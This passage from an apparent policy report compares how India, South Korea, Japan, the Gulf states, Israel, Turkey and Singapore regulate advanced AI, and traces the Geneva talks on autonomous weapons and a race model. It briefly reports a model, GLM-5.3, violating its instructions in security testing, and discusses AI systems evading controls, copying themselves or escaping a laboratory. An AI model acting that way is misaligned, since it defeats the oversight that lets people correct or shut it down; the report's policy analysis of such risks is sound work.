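The main remedy is a person at critical decision points who can review or override the system's actions. The committee admits that this fails where machines act too fast, as in high-speed trading, and suggests circuit breakers and automatic limits there. A trading program can lose large sums in a second, but it stays on its owner's computers and does not bypass the breaker. The section on loss of control recommends monitoring and audit trails, which would also help against a system that did evade controls, but it mentions no tests for deception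 or self-copying.

India's guidelines are voluntary and cannot forbid anything, although official descriptions make them sound stronger. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, describes them as "mandating" human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors. ANI's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025) reports that a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, made the claim in its title to parliament. The central bank could use its existing powers to stop a lender from using a reckless trading agent, but nobody has a clear power to stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model. The guidelines count as policy on the four-grade scale.

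India has spent more on widening access to AI. By February 2026 its national programme had made over 38,000 graphics processors available at subsidised prices, with a target of 100,000, and was supporting 570 data laboratories, many of them in smaller cities. The committee also wants the country's AI Safety Institute funded to do research, draft standards and test systems. It proposes a national database where companies could report AI incidents without being penalised. This should encourage honest reporting, but companies would also face no penalty for failing to report.

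### South Korea's threshold

South Korea already has a binding law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials called it the first in the world to include safety duties for frontier models. The act regulates "high-impact" AI according to its use, for example in energy, transport or finance. Article 32 separately covers "high-performance" AI, based mainly on how much computation went into training, so a single system can fall under both sets of rules.

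The threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, counted over all of training. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the figure as operations per second, an easy error because the abbreviation FLOPS has both meanings. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), an operator above the threshold may have to run a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the government. Another firm, Baker Botts, notes that a draft notice combined the threshold with further risk-based criteria.

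*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the law came into force, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took several times 10²⁶ operations to train, so the extra criteria probably excluded such models. The government also promised not to investigate or punish anyone for at least a year. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a fault faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,300).

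The Korean rule is therefore legally binding, but the burden it imposes (*C* in the earlier inequality) is so small that a government with no fear of runaway AI would pass it too, if only to be first. Kim Kyeong-man, deputy minister at the science ministry, said the law had passed because the country needed a foundation for further discussion, and that its purpose was not to stop development.

Members of South Korea's National Assembly introduced nine amendments to the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, from the conservative opposition, would let the state designate and manage models that gravely endanger national security or public safety. Another, from the ruling party, would require companies to fix an AI agent's permissions in advance and to manage the risk of malfunction when it connects to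 outside systems. The second bill comes closer to addressing loss of control, because it covers agents that malfunction without being attacked.

Korean lawyers have noticed the same gap. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that critics at a Seoul event in November said the act doesn't make clear who must manage which system and offers too little to victims when an AI acting on its own causes an accident. Wang (2026), in *South Korea updates AI safeguards as Microsoft sets shutdown rules*, reports that the government has been updating its security guidance for agents that work with limited human supervision.

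Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, went further than the act well before it took effect. Its 2024 safety framework treats loss of control as one of two main dangers, alongside misuse, and calls for reassessing its most capable models every three months. South Korea's state AI Safety Institute opened the same year. The act exempts AI used only for defence or national security, and Naver's framework doesn't restrain the army either.

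### Japan's bill

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the state may investigate, give guidance and, if necessary, publish a company's name. The country's second basic plan, from July 2026, still aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", but it also warns of large failures caused by chains of malfunctions, and of agents that autonomously find and attack weaknesses in computer systems. The plan promises a review of the act.

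A Cabinet Office working group for the review first met on 28 October and saw a first draft two weeks later, described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The outline of 18 November would require providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. It covers systems that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with weapons such as germs or explosives, and also AI that causes grave disruption by behaving unexpectedly. This last category would include at least the milder forms of loss of control.

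Providers could be penalized for refusing to report or to follow the state's instructions, but not simply for having weak safeguards. The working group wanted penalties because some companies had declined to cooperate with investigations under the present act. According to 日本時事新聞, the outline sets no performance threshold. Papers for the group compared the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations with California's 10²⁶. The law would cover foreign services once enough people in Japan used them.

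Companies disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers. Google asked it to avoid duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, feared that domestic companies would carry most of the burden if the rules did not apply to foreign ones, a concern the outline accepts.

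On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of a bill, which it had not yet submitted to parliament. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) gives the proposed penalties as fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison. The outline lists both cyberattacks and AI that goes out of control, so both probably motivated the bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) stresses cyberattacks, whereas IT之家, relaying the Kyodo news agency, names out-of-control AI among the threats.

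If parliament passes it in this form, the law would be stronger evidence of concern than the Korean one, because companies could not ignore the penalties so easily. But the duties fall on providers of AI services, so a model that a laboratory uses only internally would apparently not be covered, as is the case under China's Interim Measures.

Japan also has a state body for testing models, its AI Safety Institute. The government planned to double the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). Under the second plan, the institute is to evaluate frontier models. The plan also calls for technical standards that build control functions into a model's design. Japan is more reserved abroad. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for closer cooperation on AI safety at a meeting in France in November 2026 but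 did not sign its final document, according to Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026).

### What the Gulf states promise in return for chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and land, but they need American chips. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Saudi Arabia founded a state-owned AI company, Humain, the same month. Both countries also train models, including the UAE's Falcon and K2 Think and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM.

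In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Microsoft, which had obtained licences for its Emirati data centres two months earlier, described cybersecurity and physical safeguards. The governments have not published the full terms, but the parts they have disclosed concern the risk that chips might be smuggled to China or rented remotely by Chinese customers. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment to satisfy Washington.

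None of the known conditions covers how models running on the chips behave. The United States could have required, for example, that nobody use the chips for a very large training run without first testing the model for deception. A data centre could therefore meet every known condition and still train a model that its operators cannot control. In November 2025, Humain agreed to build a 500-megawatt site for Elon Musk's xAI, which later received an overall F in the Future of Life Institute's index. Some safeguards, such as guards and network monitoring, would help incidentally, because they make it harder to steal a model's weights and perhaps harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

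Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is known to have a binding domestic safety rule for advanced models. The UAE adopted a charter in 2024 that endorses human oversight, but a year later its government announced that an AI system would be used as an adviser in cabinet meetings from January 2026. The government would probably have waited if it feared losing control of AI. In April 2025 the Saudi telecommunications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on jurisdiction, which would let foreign states keep data in the kingdom under their own laws. The most relevant Emirati document is the frontier safety framework that G42 published in 2025. It sets thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and lists autonomous operation as a subject to address later.

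### Weapons rules in Israel and Turkey

Radar-hunting drones have existed for decades. Israel Aerospace Industries exported its version, the Harpy, to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, among others. Turkey has since become a large drone exporter itself. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, which could strike without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had picked a human target by itself, and the maker, STM, said an operator has to choose the target.

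Israel and Turkey both regulate who may buy such weapons. Under a 2007 law, an Israeli company needs one licence to market a weapon abroad and usually another to export it. Turkish producers need permits from the defence ministry. Officials reviewing an application may consider whether the customer is an enemy or an unreliable ally, but neither system is known to limit how much autonomy a weapon may have.

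Rules on use are harder to judge. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon is lawful, but Israel and Turkey have not joined it. Israel says that its military lawyers review new weapons anyway, but the results are secret. The US Defense Department has published a directive requiring senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, and neither Israel nor Turkey is publicly known to have an equivalent.

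Neither government has published much about loss of control, and neither has a binding rule on frontier models. Israel does have expertise. Irregular, the security company that saw GLM-5.3 violate its instructions, has Israeli founders and tests models for leading laboratories. Because that work is private, it is not evidence of what the government fears.

### Singapore as a go-between

Singapore trades heavily with both the United States and China and has no frontier developer to protect. Its national language model, SEA-LION, used American open-weight models as a base before a 2025 version switched to Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore can therefore invite both sides without appearing to act for either.

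In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese institutions. Xue Lan, who chairs the Chinese science ministry's expert committee, helped plan the meeting with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and others. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling them after deployment. Control includes monitoring, reliable ways to shut a system down, and methods for overseeing AI that is more capable than its overseers.

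The most useful idea in the document is that rivals can share some safety research without giving away an advantage. Aircraft makers compete for orders but share information about crashes, since any crash frightens passengers away from all of them. Rivals might share a better way to detect deception for a similar reason. The comparison is weaker for safety methods that also make a model more useful, because a company may want to keep those to itself to stay competitive.

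The consensus is a non-binding public statement by scientists and has no budget, though it is unusually specific about what they would like to study. Singapore also has an AI safety institute, and in January 2026 it published a voluntary framework for AI agents, in which it advises companies to limit an agent's powers and keep people accountable for it.

| Country | Main worry | Binding rule on advanced models | Research on loss of control |
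|---|---|---|---|
| India | Exclusion from AI, and harms already visible such as deepfakes | None | Planned through the AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea | Losing access to US models and falling behind | Yes, from 10²⁶ operations plus risk criteria; no penalties for at least a year | State institute; Naver's framework |
| Japan | Cyberattacks and dependence on foreigners | Not yet; bill in preparation, no threshold | State institute; work on control functions |
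| United Arab Emirates | Access to chips | None known | Some at companies and universities |
| Saudi Arabia | Access to chips | None known | Little published |
| Israel | Military threats | None known | Mostly private |
| Turkey | Dependence on foreign arms | None known | Little published |
| Singapore | A split between US and Chinese AI | None | State institute; Singapore Consensus |

### Whether safety rules keep poorer states behind

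Some officials and scholars in developing countries regard talk of runaway AI as a luxury for rich countries, which already have working hospitals and electricity. A harsher criticism is that safety rules are a way to keep poorer states behind. A government can believe this and still take the danger of runaway AI seriously.

India sees a precedent for a worldwide cap on AI training in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states that had already tested bombs keep them and asked everyone else to abstain. India refused to join, and its politicians called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". A cap could work the same way, because anyone who had already trained a model more powerful than the cap allows would still have it. In the foreword to India's AI guidelines, S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, complains that a few global players hold most of the computing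 power, data and models.

How much a rule would hurt depends on its type and on where the threshold is set. If each of India's 38,000 subsidised processors does 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training, all of them together would need about eleven weeks to reach the Korean threshold of 10²⁶. An Indian start-up with a few hundred processors would fall far short of it. With the planned 100,000 processors, the time would drop to about a month, so a threshold that doesn't affect India now may later apply to its national champions. The objection is much stronger against a ban on crossing the threshold, which would then remove any chance of catching up, than against a duty to test models, which would cost them some money.

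The suspicion has some basis, because a restriction like the one on Mythos 5 could leave Chinese open-weight models as the only advanced option for a poorer country with no domestic developer like Naver.

The idea that poorer states don't care about the danger has less support. India's committee gave loss of control its own section in its guidelines, and Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Like Russia, poorer states could suffer from an agent that escaped from a foreign laboratory, and their banks and power stations often have weaker defences.

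Surveys give the luxury claim some support. A 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39% in advanced ones. But wealth does not explain the pattern well. A Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries that year found that only 16% of people in South Korea, a rich country, were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% of Americans. Pew also found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, which fits a preference for national rules better than indifference to risk. None of these questions covered loss of control, and people who are excited about chatbots may still want to be able to shut AI systems down.

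In July 2024 more than 140 states sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which shows how widely these countries want access. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint an international scientific panel on AI. Only Paraguay and the United States, which leads in building AI, voted against. Most developing countries that voted therefore supported a panel that will study AI's risks. But the panel will also study the benefits, and a seat on it is a form of access, so the vote is only mild evidence that they fear the technology itself.

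## Autonomous weapons and the dispute over a treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and still disagree about which ones to ban. Much of the argument is about definitions, because a treaty would restrict only the weapons that fit its definition. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) attribute these seemingly technical disputes to each state's interest in what a treaty would leave out.

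### China's "unacceptable" weapons

In April 2018 China's delegation said it wanted a new protocol to the CCW, meaning an additional treaty under the convention, that would ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The proposal did not extend to developing them. A Chinese working paper from the same month listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
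- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while they carry out their task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their own abilities beyond what people expected.

In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with these characteristics "unacceptable" and said states should prohibit them. It considered other highly autonomous weapons "acceptable" if people could suspend them at any time and they complied with international humanitarian law.

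A loitering drone shows how narrow the unacceptable class is. A commander might send one to circle over the front for two hours. Its software compares the camera picture with stored images of military vehicles and picks a vehicle, and the drone dives on it. Nobody has to approve the attack, but an operator can recall the drone by radio. The drone is lethal, so it has the first characteristic. China would still accept it because it lacks the other four, since a person can intervene and end the mission, the software attacks only certain targets, and it learns nothing new in flight.

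The answer is less clear if the enemy jams the radio. Nobody can then recall the drone, which is one mark of an unacceptable weapon, but it still chooses its targets by fixed criteria. Armies want autonomy largely so that weapons can keep working when the link to the operator fails.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons much more broadly, as any weapon that, once activated, strikes by itself when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. The loitering drone fits this definition whether or not anyone can recall it.

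Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. It would allow other weapons it defines as autonomous, but would limit their types of target and the area and duration of their use, and would require a person to be able to intervene. A drone that attacked only radars could remain legal within those limits.

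The weapon China calls unacceptable is one that its own army can no longer control. This is closer to the worry about losing control of AI than to the ICRC's concern that machines take over decisions to attack. No general would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing by banning it, and the proposal is weak evidence of restraint. But it suggests that Chinese diplomats were thinking about machines escaping human control six years before the first AI Safety Governance Framework described the problem.

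### What the Chinese army is building

The weapons China is known to have fall outside its proposed ban. China bought the radar-hunting Harpy drone from Israel in the 1990s and in 2017 displayed a similar one of its own, the ASN-301. Its 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army showed uncrewed aircraft designed to fly beside crewed fighters, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots.

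Reuters reported the following month that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that uses a DeepSeek model to carry out combat-support tasks by itself. Chinese patents and tenders described drones that would recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. These documents are good evidence of what the army wants, but they do not show that China has used a weapon that attacks people without human approval. China has not fought a war in which it could have used one.

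Chinese officers also have practical reasons for caution. In 2024, Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed Chinese-language articles by defence specialists and found widespread doubts that military AI was reliable enough to trust. A commander with such doubts may keep a person in charge even without a treaty. But that restraint would last only until the systems improved, while a treaty would still apply.

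### The draft text in Geneva

A group of government experts, open to all parties to the CCW, has done most of the work on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the elements in a draft that he revised after each round of talks. Many states favour a two-tier structure that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and restrict the rest.

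The group disagreed even about the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it because it is in the group's name and mandate. Most states wanted to delete it, according to Bruun and colleagues. These states argued that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and that the word could exempt weapons that only wound people or destroy property. For example, a ban on lethal weapons might not cover a drone that attacked unstaffed power stations, even if hospitals lost their electricity.

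States also disagreed over whether the definition should cover only weapons that do all three of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. India, Japan and Singapore wanted this limit because they feared that looser wording would cover ordinary guided missiles. Britain, New Zealand, Panama and Switzerland replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The difference matters for a simple homing missile that flies to an area and steers towards the hottest object it finds. Such a missile selects and engages a target but barely identifies it, so its maker could argue that a definition requiring all three excludes it.

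The chair proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise on what people must still do. Most states endorsed the phrase in 2025, though India and Israel had reservations. The wording allows less supervision of a missile-defence gun on a ship in open sea than of a drone over a town, but it also leaves each army to judge the context for itself.

The experts finished their talks in September 2026. On the last scheduled day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition might prevent any agreement. The next day nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text had lost much of its content during the talks. By then more than 70 states supported using the group's elements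 as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

### Russian and American objections

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. In 2023, its delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that international law fully applies to these weapons and needs no adaptation. According to the United Nations' meeting record, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he also said they can outperform a human operator and reduce errors. Russia opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. This position suits its army, which, according to Ukrainian intelligence, already uses a drone designed to choose its own targets.

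Most governments at the November 2026 conference replied that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions, according to the legal news service Jurist. Before an attack, a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. That is difficult for someone who launches a drone without knowing what it will hit two hours later, or where. Egypt's delegate replied differently in 2023, saying that even an algorithm that could determine what is legal could never determine what is ethical.

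Russia may be right that some autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than tired and frightened soldiers. That is a reason to test each weapon and permit the accurate ones, which a two-tier treaty would allow, but it does not show that rules are unnecessary.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. It regards human judgment and control as useful guidance for obeying humanitarian law, but not as legal requirements. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC believe that the law already implies such a requirement. If the United States is right, states that want to oblige armies to keep a person in control need a new treaty. A treaty would mostly put an existing duty in writing if Austria is right, and law-abiding armies would lose little by accepting it. Either way, anyone who says that people must stay in control will find it harder to oppose a treaty on the grounds that existing law suffices.

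The practical case for voluntary norms is that governments can revise them quickly as the technology changes, and that they do not restrict a careful army while a rival cheats. Supporters of a treaty answer that a government can drop a voluntary norm as soon as it becomes inconvenient, and the American record since 2023 supports that argument.

### Votes at the General Assembly

Austria and a changing group of co-sponsors have put a resolution on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly every year since 2023. The First Committee votes on it, usually in early November, and the full Assembly confirms the decision weeks later.

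| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

Ten fewer states voted in the full Assembly in 2023, so its lower figure does not mean that support collapsed within weeks. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains the rise in 2024 similarly, naming five states that recorded a yes only in the second vote. The committee figures for 2024 and 2025 come from two publications by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty: *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The committee's count in favour rose to 163 in 2026, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support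 UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Russia voted against the resolution in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The United States voted for it in the first two years and against it in 2025, after Trump returned to office. India opposed it in 2023, saying a parallel process would duplicate effort. In the full Assembly in 2025, India neither opposed it nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

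China abstained in 2023 and 2025. Its delegate said in 2023 that the CCW was the proper place for the subject and that the text confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". The second objection follows from China's narrow definition, because a resolution on all autonomous weapons would also cover the ones it regards as acceptable. The committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs that year, and China abstained on all except one, which recognised that AI and autonomy in weapons raise serious challenges.

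Voting for these resolutions commits a government to little. In the 2025 text, states asked the CCW parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations" but prohibited nothing. A vote against is more informative, because it puts a government in a group of about five and brings no obvious benefit beyond slowing the process. The American switch is therefore stronger evidence of Washington's position than the 164 votes in favour are of a worldwide wish for a ban. Russia and the United States also opposed a separate, broader resolution on military AI in 2025, which passed by 167 votes to 5. China neither opposed that resolution nor abstained.

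### The military AI summits

The Netherlands started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023, to cover matters beyond weapons that choose targets, such as software that recommends targets to officers. According to Just Security (2026), the hosts invited every state except Russia, which they excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine. Each summit produced a non-binding text. The United States published a non-binding text of its own in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The table shows which major powers endorsed these texts.

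| Text | United States | China | Russia | Britain, France and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Not invited | Yes |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Yes | No | Not invited | Yes |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | No | No | Not invited | Yes |

India endorsed neither of the first two summit texts. The text from The Hague was the most general of the four and the only one China accepted. The Seoul text gave more detail on what governments should do, and about 60 states endorsed it. At A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Tsagas notes in *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* that the text there recommended risk assessments and thorough testing before armies adopt AI systems. A government that refuses such modest requests in a voluntary text is unlikely to accept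 them in a treaty.

*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that the Trump administration vowed in its 2025 National Security Strategy that America would dominate autonomous weapons. A Pentagon memo of January 2026 set out a plan to adopt AI faster. Within three years, the United States went from leading the main voluntary declaration to declining the newest voluntary text. A fourth summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

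### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference every five years. At the sixth, in 2021, they failed to agree on rules for autonomous weapons after Russia and the United States opposed them, as Amnesty International UK reported at the time. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, with the experts' mandate about to run out.

Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers at such meetings include the ICRC and campaign groups. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", Deen reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

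*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Løvold writes for a newsletter that openly favours binding rules, but news agencies and Jurist describe the same outcome. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a shorter deadline of one year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

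By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate", from the 2023 mandate, had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Another heavily qualified sentence suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only where necessary.

On Friday afternoon the text proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed able to explain. Delegates replaced it first with a protocol, then with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably become a protocol, and finally with an instrument containing binding and non-binding "elements". The majority made these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations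 of any kind.

At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer said that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

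The conference adopted that version. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide its legal form only when the draft is complete. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the decision "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an AP story in Arab News, stressed the lack of a firm commitment, while *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, described a path towards an agreement.

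The new mandate is slightly stronger than the 2023 one, which required the experts to formulate elements of an instrument. They now have to produce the instrument itself. A mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty in 2024. But that mandate named a convention from the start. The loss of "protocol" in Geneva therefore matters more than the loss of "negotiate", because Russia or the United States can now accept two more years of drafting and still refuse to make the result binding.

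### How the consensus rule produced this result

Under majority voting, the states in the middle decide how strong a text will be. Under the consensus rule, the least willing state does. Suppose that each state *i* accepts any text up to a strength *aᵢ*, on a scale from 0 (no further talks) to 10 (a clear ban). The strongest text that can pass is then

min(*a₁*, *a₂*, …, *aₙ*).

If 126 of the 128 parties would accept a 9, the United States a 4 and Russia a 3, the result would be a 3, and it would stay a 3 even if all 126 moved up to a 10.

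If the majority had refused to go below 9, the result would have been 0, because the expert group's mandate was ending and renewing it also required consensus. States that wanted a treaty had more to lose than Russia if the talks collapsed, so they made nearly all the concessions. Delay also helped Russia, because the longer the talks ran past their scheduled end on Friday, the better a weak text looked compared with no text.

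Russia has also used the consensus rule in disputes over procedure, where it need not defend its position on weapons. In 2022 it resisted opening an expert meeting. After two days of deadlock, the Brazilian chair made the discussion informal, which ended recording and live streaming, according to Stop Killer Robots. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, and states again met informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024).

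Another effect is that nobody can tell how many supporters mean what they say. A government that expects Russia to block a treaty can endorse one without expecting to be bound by it. This applies to some of the 98 states and to China. Løvold and Jurist name Russia and the United States as the main obstacles in November, and neither mentions China among the states that weakened the text. That is consistent with China's support for a protocol in 2018, but the talks never got far enough for China to have to show how broad a ban it would accept.

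There is a serious case for requiring consensus. Russia's delegate said in 2023 that the expert group includes the states most active in research and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. Rules that these states accept would cover the armies most likely to use the weapons. Consensus worked in 1995, when the parties agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. But few generals thought that blinding lasers would decide a war, whereas Russia and Ukraine both regard drones that survive jamming as essential.

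### A treaty without the main military powers

States that want binding rules can negotiate them outside the CCW. Bruun and colleagues say they could do this through the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or at a separate conference outside the UN. Campaigners were already considering a separate conference in 2021. The Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares reports in *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* that regional forums in Latin America and Africa have issued joint statements calling for regulation. Their members could form the core of a binding treaty.

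The Arms Trade Treaty is an encouraging precedent for pursuing a treaty through the UN General Assembly. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and a few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. A state that will not help write a treaty may still join later, once staying out becomes awkward.

The treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) came from separate conferences. China, India, Russia and the United States have joined neither. The mine treaty still worked for many years. More than 160 states joined, most of them destroyed their stocks, and the legal trade in mines almost disappeared. Some governments outside the treaty also stopped exporting mines.

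The mine treaty's recent history is less encouraging. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave it, and had done so by early 2026. They argued that they could not give up a weapon that a threatening neighbour keeps. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia would put these states under the same pressure from the start. It would also be harder to enforce than a ban on mines, because an army can add or remove a weapon's autonomy with a software update.

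It is also uncertain how many of the 98 states would follow the process out of the CCW. Pakistan supports a protocol on autonomous weapons, but told the First Committee in 2023 that it opposes on principle concluding important treaties outside the UN. Brazil, one of the leaders in Geneva, said at the same meeting that it had stayed out of the cluster munitions convention because of the parallel process that produced it. Both objections would be weaker against a treaty made in the General Assembly. Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea described the CCW as the best or central forum.

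A treaty joined only by willing states would still have some value. It would settle a definition of autonomous weapons, which could influence courts, arms makers and export officials in countries that had not joined. European companies supply sensors and software to many armies, and a treaty could forbid them to supply parts for prohibited weapons. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the 42 states that said in 2025 they were ready to negotiate within the CCW, so the members might include several significant arms exporters. But the treaty would do little to restrain the Russian, American and Chinese programmes that prompted calls for it.

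Negotiations in the General Assembly would also reveal more about China's position than another round of CCW talks in Geneva, because Russia could not block the text on China's behalf. China would have to choose between a broad definition that might cover weapons like the ASN-301, a narrow one that its own diplomats had written, and staying outside the treaty. China said in 2023 that the CCW is the proper venue, which suggests that it would prefer to avoid this choice.

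## Why shared concern may not stop a race

The five neighbours of Russia that left the mine treaty argued that they could not give up a weapon Russia kept. A government may reason the same way about frontier models. It can fear losing control of its own AI and still build it as fast as possible, because it fears a rival's lead more. Two governments that share a concern can therefore end up in a race that neither wants.

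### An example with two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to pace their AI development or to race, and neither knows what the other will choose. The table gives illustrative values for each outcome to the state making the choice.

| Own choice | The other state paces | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 − *h* | 2 |

Here *h* is the harm a lone racer expects from its own haste, such as deploying an agent before testing whether people can shut it down.

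A state that expects no such harm has *h* = 0. It gets 5 by racing instead of 4 by pacing if the other state paces, and 2 instead of 0 if the other state races. It therefore races whatever it expects the other to do. Two such states both race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

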